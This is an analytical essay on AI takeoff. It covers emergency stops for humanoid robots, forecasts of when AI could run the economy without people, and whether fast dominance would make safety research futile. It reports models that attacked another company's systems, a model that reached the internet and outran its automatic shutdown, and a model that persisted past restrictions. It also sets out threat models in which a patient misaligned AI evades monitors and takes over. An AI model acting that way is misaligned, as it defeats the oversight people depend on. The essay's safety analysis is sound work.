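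The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches or sits before the power goes off. This takes longer and depends on the crouching software, which may be the part that has failed. Engineers can reduce the problem by running that software on a separate computer that the main AI can't alter, and by cutting the power anyway if the robot hasn't sat down after a few seconds. Waiting those few seconds is usually worth it for an ordinary fault. If an AI is attacking people, cutting the power immediately is better, because a falling robot is clearly less dangerous than the attack.

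In 2025, a committee of the International Organization for Standardization was working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively. It concerns industrial machines, so it wouldn't by itself make a humanoid safe in a home. It also wouldn't test what the AI controlling the robot was trying to achieve.

DeepMind has released a test that does examine the AI, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which checks whether a robot's AI refuses dangerous instructions disguised as routine tasks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that DeepMind presents it as a measure of resistance to these tricks, not of robot safety in general. The test is useful against people who want to misuse a robot, but a misaligned AI would be a different problem because the dangerous instructions would come from the AI itself.

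### What safety researchers say is missing

Alt and colleagues think the field lacks even a good way to define safe behaviour. More things could go wrong in a kitchen with a child in it than anyone could list in advance. An instruction that is harmless in one room can be dangerous in the next. AI models that recognise a risk when someone describes it may still fail to avoid it when they act.

Testing is also difficult because researchers can't ethically stage many of the dangerous situations with real people, and realistic trials with real robots are slow and expensive. Simulations are cheaper, but Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to recognise them as tests. If so, good behaviour in a simulated kitchen might be weak evidence of good behaviour in a real one. They admit that their list of problems reflects their current intuitions, and their new laboratory exists to work on those problems,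 so the list is best read as a research agenda rather than a set of findings.

Alt and colleagues also argue that robots will need their own safety methods, because the AI that controls them will differ from language models in design and training. The results of autumn 2026 weaken this argument. In Playground's ranking, general-purpose language models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. If the models that write code also run robots, more of the existing work on language models should carry over. Alt and colleagues say they would change their minds about needing separate methods for the models themselves if strong physical skills emerged from text alone. Models like Astra don't quite meet that condition, because they also learn from images. Either way, Alt and colleagues would want fast ways to observe robots and intervene.

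Their claim that robots would be harder to switch off than chatbots is more persuasive. A company can withdraw a chatbot by changing what runs on its own servers, but a fleet of robots may be spread over warehouses, hospitals and private homes, and the robots can move. If a remote stop signal worked on 99 per cent of 82,000 humanoids, people would still have to find the other 820. Waiting for the batteries to run out might not help, because even the first Apollo could plug itself in. A robot that can reach its own hardware might also remove a safety device, so Alt and colleagues expect protections on the robot itself to be harder to secure.

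A permanent connection to every robot would make a remote stop more reliable. However, an attacker or a misaligned AI that took over the connection could command the whole fleet, and few people want a machine in their home that a company can watch and steer at all times. If the robots depend on a large model in a data centre, switching off the data centre leaves them with only their simple balancing programs, but this would not work on robots that each carry their own copy of the model.

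A body can also make an AI easier to stop. Software can copy itself to another computer in minutes, but a robot is in one place at a time, and people can see it, block its way or pull it over with a rope. This helps people less as the number of robots grows, and it doesn't help them stop copies of the same AI running elsewhere.

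## How soon machines could run without people

An AI would depend on people to run power stations, mine metals and repair the machines that make computer chips. If it killed them before machines could do that work, it would lose the electricity and hardware it needs, however many robots it controlled.

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Intelligence alone isn't enough. If an AI knew how to run a power grid but relied on people to do the work, and those people died, it would have to build and deploy robots before the power failed. Just to stay switched on, it would have to maintain the electricity supply, the data centres and the chips inside them. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations to run them.

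Dominance requires less than self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Those people might have no freedom, but the AI would need them alive. Self-sufficiency therefore matters most for the risk of extinction and for how much bargaining power people would have after a takeover.

### How many people AI needs

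Nobody has counted the people whose work keeps today's AI running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation held after a debate on Twitter, Cotra and Lee guess that there are tens of millions. Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who has followed self-driving cars and delivery robots.

An AI could become dangerously independent well before the number of people it needs reaches zero. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. An AI might keep a thousand workers on one guarded site. To keep 30 million at work in mines, ports and factories around the world, it would need something like a government, and strikes could seriously harm it. Going from 30 million to 1,000 takes about 15 halvings, so to get there within ten years, the number would have to halve every eight months.

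Lee doubts that thousands of people would be enough, even if millions of robots did most of the work. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its tasks, someone has to be at that mine, and the world has many such places. But he agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly what it told them. This might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, although Lee hopes people wouldn't accept it.

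### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The need for people would shrink fastest if robots and factories built more robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI watches each task and gives advice in real time. Forethought estimates that more productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving into manual work would double it again. Together these gains multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10 times today's physical output. That seems optimistic as a quick gain. Good advice can't make a steelworks already running near capacity produce ten times as much steel, and a country where most people already do manual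 work can't double its manual workforce. AI would also depend on human labour more than ever during this stage.

In the second stage, robots replace those hands. A network of factories run by AI would make the parts for the machines that make the parts for more factories, though no single robot would copy itself. In the third stage, the machines become very small, because small things can reproduce faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks robot doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. The comparison is loose because fruit flies make only more fruit flies, from food that other organisms have produced, whereas these machines would have to make an entire industrial economy out of rock, air and sunlight.

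Forethought expects all this to start later than the intelligence explosion and go more slowly. A company that trains a better AI can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

### The first doubling

The robot doubling time is how long it takes for the stock of robots and other machines that do physical work to double. The last doubling in the number of robots took six years, with people in charge. Forethought gives two estimates of how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

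The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing the capital by the annual value added gives 2.1 years. Forethought lists both figures in billions and inverts the fraction, but its result is right. The figures must be in trillions, because *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder, puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion.

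Some corrections lengthen the 2.1-year figure, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation ignores the human labour that goes into making new capital. Other corrections shorten it, because automated factories can run day and night, and Forethought thinks better management by AI could make them 2 to 4 times as productive. Forethought's overall estimate is about a year or less.

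The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and might be twice as productive, so it would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the $100,000 assumes that the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over about ten years. For the number of robots to double in two years, new factories would have to recover their cost in two years, which makes their share of each robot's cost five times as high. In the worst case, factories account for the whole $100,000, and the true cost is $500,000. A robot would earn $480,000 in two years, so it would still nearly break even. Building faster also raises costs. A five-month doubling would require new factories to be built within weeks, whereas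 they now take one to two years.

These corrections raise the second estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers it to about one year, guessing that half the cost of building a robot goes to human thinking that AI could do almost for free. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first, and elsewhere in the note says only that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, so one year is possible but looks like the fast end of the range.

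### From 10,000 robots to 10 million

Ten million robots working around the clock would put in as many hours as about 42 million people working 40 hours a week. Cotra and Lee think AI now needs tens of millions of people, so ten million robots is a useful target, provided they could do the same jobs.

Getting from 10,000 robots to about 10 million takes ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. Ten doublings would then cut the cost of a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000.

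If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought expects this to happen after every one to five doublings. The table shows what happens if it takes two.

| Robots | Length of each of the last two doublings | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | – | 0 |
| 40,000 | 1 year | 2 |
| 160,000 | 6 months | 3 |
| 640,000 | 3 months | 3.5 |
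| 2.6 million | 6 weeks | 3.75 |
| 10.2 million | 3 weeks | 3.9 |

The whole process takes 3.9 years instead of ten. It would take 2 years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and 7.5 years if it doubled after every five. If cost falls 20 per cent per doubling, the growth rate would double after about every three doublings, and the process would take 5.4 years.

The bottom of the table is hard to believe because the last four doublings take less than five months in total, and no one has ever built a large factory that fast. If each doubling took at least six months, reaching 10 million would take six years.

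### What people are building now

Epoch AI has published estimates of current production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give the following figures.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
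| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot shipments have continued to grow in 2026, but the counts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports counts for the first half of the year that range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites nearly 25,000 from the market research firm IDC. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000.

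Humanoid production is therefore already doubling faster than Forethought's estimate for robots that build robots. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because people do most of the building, the starting numbers were tiny, and few buyers yet want humanoids for productive work. Denain and Rivière consider the trend too unusual to rely on.

They also looked for parts that would run out. Cameras and batteries are plentiful, but the world makes few high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs about six of one type, and factories make about 3 million of those a year, enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding.

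Denain and Rivière think that if robots became good enough at manual work to set off a rush of demand at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. This assumes that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion without help from robots. If the robots were useful enough, millions of them could exist within a few years without any industrial explosion.

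### An economy made of machines

Robots are only a small part of what a self-sufficient AI would need. Binder's series estimates how fast a whole automated economy could grow, using government tables of what each American industry buys from the others.

A simplified version with one industry shows the method. Suppose that $1 of output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of machinery, and that producing $1 a year takes machines and buildings worth 50 cents. After paying for materials and wear, the industry has 40 cents left to invest:

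growth rate = (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.8 per year

At that rate, output doubles in about 0.87 years (ln 2 / 0.8). Binder makes the same calculation for 398 industries at once and finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest. The table shows the results for factories that run day and night, with complications added one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
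|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a replacement for fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

This agrees well with Forethought, but the two aren't independent. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting its first method. Both compare the value of machines with the value of what they produce, and both assume that machines can do all the work. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only if full automation doesn't happen.

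Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries, with plenty of consumer goods production and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models a shift in this mix and finds that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more years to double again. Robots could multiply much faster, from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years. An AI that started from today's industry would therefore wait years for a much larger physical economy, even if it had perfect robots on the first day.

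Better methods could shorten later doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, and brings back older production methods that used more labour and less machinery. These changes reduce its estimated doubling time to between four and eight months. Delays matter more at that speed, because at least one doubling passes before a factory that takes a year to build is finished.

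### Would materials, energy or chips run out?

Raw materials are unlikely to limit the first few doublings. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Copper would get harder to find, but aluminium could replace it in most wiring. Oil is the exception. Binder calculates that building four times today's capital would use up most of what remains. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would do severe damage to the climate.

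Energy is a stronger objection. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that an electricity industry built from today's solar panels would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, so an economy that ran on them couldn't double in a few months. It also describes a thin plastic solar film, designed to last only a year, that could generate as much energy in about ten days as was used to make it. Energy production might then double within weeks. But nobody has built this film, and it relies on materials that nobody yet uses at this scale. Even if it worked, factories might not be able to produce robots and chips that fast.

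Chips are the hardest case. An engineer at a Samsung chip factory argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that AI would raise the industry's growth rate by only 20 to 30 per cent over two to three years, even if it could do all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available. Advanced chip capacity would then grow by about 17 to 18 per cent a year instead of 14, and would still take more than four years to double.

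The engineer gives several reasons. The lithography machines for the most advanced chips cost about $300 million each, come from a single company and take months to assemble. A wafer can take months to go through thousands of steps, and a fault introduced at step 50 may not appear until step 350. Factories usually need one to two years of trial and error before enough of their chips work. Extra technicians wouldn't help much, because machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repair.

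The engineer admits that the 20 to 30 per cent is a guess, but the delays are real, and Binder's tables may understate them. The tables record chips mainly as a cost, and a tenfold rise in the cost of chips and robots hardly changes the result. But money doesn't quickly shorten a long wait for a machine that only one company can build.

This objection is better evidence against rapid growth than against self-sufficiency. An AI whose robots could keep today's chip factories running would no longer need people, even if its computing power doubled only every four or five years. It might not need many new chips for its first robots either. Binder uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. On that estimate, a current server could run about 30 robots, so ten million robots would need about 330,000 servers. The servers would cost about $90 billion, less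 than the $300 billion for the robots' bodies at $30,000 each. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, though, so the number of servers could be far higher or lower.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten (by early 2036). Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

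Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better software could suddenly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, which lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands.

Binder has good evidence for Cotra's side. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook. Crude hands can evidently do a lot when a good mind controls them. Robots' recent rapid gains from new software also fit this view.

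Lee's point about repair is harder to answer. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks after a few days. Suppose each robot needed parts worth 10 per cent of its price every week. In a year, the fleet would need parts worth about five times its own price, so it could never double in that time, however clever its software was. If each robot needed those parts only once a year, repairs would not rule out doubling. Current reliability figures would therefore be strong evidence about who is right, but neither of them cites any.

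The second disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by experiment. Her answer is persuasive for chip factories, where the rewards are enormous, but weaker for the many small suppliers they depend on, where automation pays less. She relies on general-purpose robots to automate the suppliers' work.

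Lee also expects the last 1 per cent of each job to stay human for a long time, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and only needs someone to bring it parts. Binder's reply to this kind of objection is that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because automation would free everyone from the other 19. This supports fast growth, but it doesn't show that the economy could run without people. An economy 20 times as large that still needed a person for one task in 20 would collapse without them, just as today's would. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while the AI still couldn't survive killing everyone.

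Finally, Lee is cautious because six years before the conversation he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, and they still haven't, though the company that makes them has grown a great deal. He thinks replacing people would take 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable humanoids, and he expects that many to exist 10 to 20 years after the first one with all the necessary abilities. If 10 million were enough and took four to six years to build, robots that can do nearly all physical work would have to exist by about 2030 to 2032 to meet Cotra's date. That deadline could be later if companies built the bodies before the software was ready.

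Cotra also allows for a route that needs few large robots. A superintelligence might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades. It would depend on physical experiments, which AI can't speed up at will, but if it worked, the number of humanoid robots would hardly matter.

### What each of them would watch

Cotra and Lee would both look at how many humanoids companies make and how well the robots work. Cotra would also like a graph of improvements in robot hands, and would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee cares particularly about cost and ease of repair. He says rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

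By that test, the 2026 shipments support Cotra's view, but only modestly, because so many humanoids still go to laboratories and shows. Repeat orders from factories that have used the robots for a year would be much better evidence.

Cotra most wants a detailed map of everything that AI production requires, with the number of people who do each job. Researchers could then track how many human workers AI still needs, and whether specialised machines or humanoids are replacing them. This would be more informative than counting robots, because a million new humanoids might still be unable to replace one essential group of technicians.

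People might also notice an AI that was trying to become independent. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see ordinary robot factories and attack them before the AI could finish. The AI might therefore secretly take control of one country first and build there. But secrecy may be unnecessary if people want the factories, as they do in *AI 2027*. Binder expects companies and governments to compete to build them, because any country that refused would fall behind one that didn't. Counting the robots in such a factory would not reveal whether the AI running it intended to keep working for people once it no longer needed them.

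## Would fast dominance make other safety research pointless?

An AI that had stopped needing people might show no outward sign of it, so the first clear warning could come too late. This possibility gives the futility claim much of its force. The full argument has three premises:

1. The first strongly superhuman AI settles the outcome.
2. It arrives before most safety research has matured.
3. Research that hasn't matured by then doesn't affect what the AI wants or can do.

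If all three premises are true, most safety research makes no difference, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. Suppose a team needs five more years to build a reliable detector of deception in AI. If premise 1 is false and power stays divided among many AIs and people, the detector can still help with later systems. If premise 2 is false, the detector is ready in time and premise 3 doesn't apply to it. If premise 3 is false, the team's early results might still change how a company trains the first superhuman AI.

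Premise 1 is doubtful if slow experiments or nuclear deterrence would stop an AI from using its intelligence to gain control. But the premise doesn't strictly require fast dominance. In *AI 2027*, people lose their last chance to intervene more than two years before the AI takes over completely.

### Why finished research might fail too

A stronger version of the argument applies premise 3 even to research that is ready in time. A misaligned AI that is waiting for a chance to gain dominance behaves well until it expects to succeed, so tests on weaker AIs cover only the period when aligned and misaligned AIs behave alike.

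Suppose a laboratory tests a safety method on 1,000 weak AIs and the method works every time. The laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the method's failure rate on AIs of that kind is below about 0.3 per cent. But the first AI able to take over is a different kind, because it has a better reason to misbehave than any of the others had. The 1,000 successes are therefore weak evidence that the method will work on it, and if the method fails, there may be no chance to try again.

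*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a mild example from July 2026. It reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods, after monitoring revealed behaviour that its existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI, earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. The same persistence had helped it with a famous mathematics problem. So a method can fail on a new model simply because the model is better at its job, even if it isn't hiding anything.

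If no method carried over, premise 2 would be unnecessary, since finishing the research early wouldn't help. But the objection is strongest against methods that judge an AI by its behaviour. When an AI crosses its threshold for attacking, its behaviour changes suddenly, but its goals and inner workings barely change. A method that shaped those goals, or read them directly from the model's activations, might work on both sides of the threshold. Nobody has shown that such a method would work on a superintelligence, so this is a reason to prefer research on these methods, but not to be confident in them.

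The usual practical advice is more modest: work only on research that can produce useful results within the next few years. For example, a researcher might improve the monitoring of current models instead of starting a ten-year research programme. People who give this advice have already given up part of the futility argument, because they assume that some research is useful.

The advice is good to the extent that short timelines are likely. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts imply that a research project finishing at the end of 2027 has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being ready before AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That cuts the project's expected value roughly in half, but many projects would still be worth doing.

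Sarma and colleagues consider the same problem for governments. They accept that if AI reaches human level within one to four years, events could overtake much of the preparation they recommend, but they say this is a reason to prepare urgently.

### How early research could reach later AIs

People may never need to align a superintelligence directly. If AI designs its own successors, human research has to succeed in aligning the AI that begins the process, and that AI can then help align the next one.

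Suppose people train one AI, which designs a second, which designs a third, which designs a fourth. An aligned AI has a 90 per cent chance of producing an aligned successor, and a misaligned AI never does. If the first AI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, the fourth has a 58 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9³). If human research raises the first AI's chance to 95 per cent, the fourth's rises to 69 per cent. The research therefore makes the fourth AI more likely to be aligned, even though nobody has tested the research on any AI after the first.

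Companies already plan to rely on AI in a similar way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve as its models do.

AI could also finish research that people had only begun. If it worked 20 times as fast as they did, two years of remaining work would take about five weeks, though work that had to wait for slow experiments wouldn't speed up much. Using AI this way would be dangerous if it was misaligned, because it could hand over a method with a flaw that it knew how to exploit. People would need a way to check its work, so methods for doing that may be the most useful ones to finish first.

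The weak point is the number of handovers. With ten handovers instead of three, the last AI would have only a 35 per cent chance of being aligned, even if the first were perfectly aligned. A very fast takeoff could fit many handovers into a few weeks, leaving little time for anyone to check them.

### Could people stop in time?

Premise 2 treats the arrival of a superhuman AI as fixed, but people can delay it if they find evidence of danger. OpenAI did so more than once in 2026. That summer, after its models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

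The next incident came on September 20, when a model in training gained access to the public internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The wider pause seems to have begun about five days later. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision a few hours after a company announcement on Friday, September 25. Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day suspension, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*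 (2026).

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company designed it to work even when other systems fail, and to stop the models if the Control Room itself goes down. But someone or something has to detect the problem first. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the total response time.

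The table compares these times with two possible takeoffs. One lasts two days, which is fast in Bostrom's sense, and the other lasts six months.

| Response | Time | Share of a two-day takeoff | Share of a six-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room stops a model after a decision | 35 seconds | 0.02% | almost nothing |
| Alert, check and stop, on OpenAI's targets | about 1 hour | 2% | 0.02% |
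| September 20, from breach to stop | about 2¾ hours | 6% | 0.06% |
| September, from breach to wider pause | about 5 days | more than all of it | 3% |
| September, from breach to restart | 11 days | more than all of it | 6% |

A company that responded as OpenAI did in September could therefore pause during a six-month takeoff, with most of it still to come. In a two-day takeoff, it could stop one model but would have no time to decide on anything broader. Governments are slower still. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, mention that America's drug regulator held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

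MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask what would have happened if the past century's technology had arrived ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier decision. Faster technology doesn't make people think faster, so they may respond in time but still decide badly.

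The September incident is good evidence that safety research on current models can lead to a pause. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet, but monitoring caught the breach, as the company had expected it would. Without monitoring, the breach might have lasted much longer. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of the amount used by the work it monitors.

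The incident is weaker evidence about a patient, misaligned AI. That AI would try to avoid setting off an alert, and the Control Room can't respond to a problem nobody has noticed. The Control Room also wouldn't stop a copy running elsewhere, because it covers only OpenAI's own research systems.

An 11-day pause also gives researchers only 11 more days. If an important method needs two more years, premise 2 remains true unless the pause lasts far longer or happens many times. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days after the wider halt seems to have begun, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but OpenAI treats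 this as a long-term aim and admits that each new level of AI capability makes it difficult.

### Pausing alone

A pause by one company may let another take the lead. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, because it thought its safeguards prevented the behaviour that would require one. Neither company was stopping development altogether. Condon reports that the heads of both companies have called for a slowdown, but President Trump has rejected "putting on brakes" because he wants to keep America's lead over China.

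By December, OpenAI was proposing common rules that would require companies to prove their safeguards work before taking AI past a series of agreed limits, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal doesn't yet set the first limit or explain how to pass the check. OpenAI also wants governments to change incentives and help with monitoring, because it doesn't expect companies to manage the pace by themselves (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

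Such rules would make some research more valuable. A government that wants to limit dangerous AI needs a test that measures the danger, and two rivals that agree to pause need a way to check that both have paused. This research can matter by changing when anyone builds a superintelligence, even if it doesn't directly change the superintelligence's goals.

According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were taking precautions such as slowing some releases and giving new models to selected partners first.

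Holding back a release can protect the public from ordinary misuse, but it would do little against an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside a company. Altman's remark is some evidence that warnings can reach the people in charge, but weaker evidence that those people will act soon enough.

### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

The futility argument also assumes that the outcome depends only on the AI's goals and abilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a similar assumption the "all or nothing" view. On this view, humanity either fails to align AI and loses control for good, or succeeds and then uses AI to solve every other problem.

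They reject this partly because alignment doesn't determine who gives the orders. A superintelligence that obeyed a small group could help that group take over a country. New weapons are another danger, and some could arrive before any superintelligence that might help defend against them. Research on these problems could matter even if it didn't affect the first superintelligence's goals.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to an aligned superintelligence. To decide which ones can wait, they consider when a problem arises, whether the chance to solve it will disappear, and whether work done now would improve the help people get later. The table lists these criteria as questions, and a "yes" to any of them is a reason to start now.

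| Question | Why waiting could fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Will the problem arise before aligned superintelligence does? | The help would come too late | A new biological weapon |
| Will early decisions set a precedent? | Later generations may find it hard to reverse | The first property claims in space |
| Will a solution take years to work? | There may be no time left to begin | Reforming a slow institution |
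| Is agreement easier before anyone knows who will win? | A winner has less reason to share | A deal to share power after the arrival of advanced AI |
| Would work now bring superintelligent help sooner? | Old rules may keep people from using it | Letting governments use advanced AI tools |
| Would it improve that help? | People may rely on untested tools | Building AI tools for better group decisions |
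| Would it change who gets the help? | A few people may control it | Keeping the best AI available to many countries |

The fourth question concerns the veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing their own position. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a race to superintelligence. Before the race, both might prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to an all-or-nothing gamble. Afterwards, the winner would have little reason to offer half.

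The last three questions are easy to overlook because they apply even to problems that a superintelligence could solve. For example, an AI could write a perfect plan for preventing a pandemic, but the plan would not help a health ministry that had banned the AI.

Designing an engine for interstellar travel probably passes the test. Nobody needs one soon, so a ten-year delay would do little harm, and a superintelligence would be much better at the engineering. Deciding who may claim other planets is harder to postpone, because the first claims could set a precedent.

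Alignment can't pass the test, because the test assumes that an aligned superintelligence will exist. People can ask a trustworthy AI to help align the next one, but they first have to make an AI they can trust.

A faster takeoff makes slow problems easier to leave for later, because superintelligent help would arrive sooner. But it also gives people less time to reform institutions or reach agreements beforehand, so work that takes a long time to have an effect has to start earlier. Someone who expected takeoff to begin in 2028 would have equally good reason to drop the star engine and to start work on the power-sharing deal immediately.

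### Choosing between two projects

Even if takeoff speed matters a great deal, it doesn't follow that everyone should plan only for a fast one. Suppose a research group can fund one of two projects, A or B, at the same cost. Project A would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if takeoff is slow and by nothing if it is fast. Project B would cut the risk by 0.5 points if takeoff is slow and 1.5 if it is fast. Call the chance of a fast takeoff f. The expected reductions are:

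A = 2(1 − f)

B = 0.5(1 − f) + 1.5f = 0.5 + f

These are equal when f is 0.5, so Project A is better if a fast takeoff is less than 50 per cent likely, and Project B is better if it is more likely than that.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Reduction from A | Reduction from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 30% | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 70% | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
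| 90% | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 1.5 points |

If "fast" means less than a year, Lifland's December 2025 estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff is 30 per cent, which makes A the better choice. Someone who put the chance at 90 per cent should choose B, but A would still cut the risk by 0.2 points. A becomes worthless only if a slow takeoff is impossible. In general, a project is worthless only if it has no effect in any scenario that might happen. Anyone making the futility argument would have to prove this for nearly all safety research.

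The calculation also shows how much forecasting is worth. Suppose the group thinks the chance of a fast takeoff is equally likely to be 30 or 70 per cent. It then has to treat the chance as 50 per cent, so either project is worth 1 point. If the group learned from better evidence which figure was right, it could choose A in one case and B in the other, for an average of 1.3 points.

The chance of a fast takeoff, f, can also change. If other people's work on international agreements cut it from 70 to 50 per cent, the value of A would rise from 0.6 points to 1. So research that looks futile on its own may be worth doing because other people are trying to make a fast takeoff less likely.

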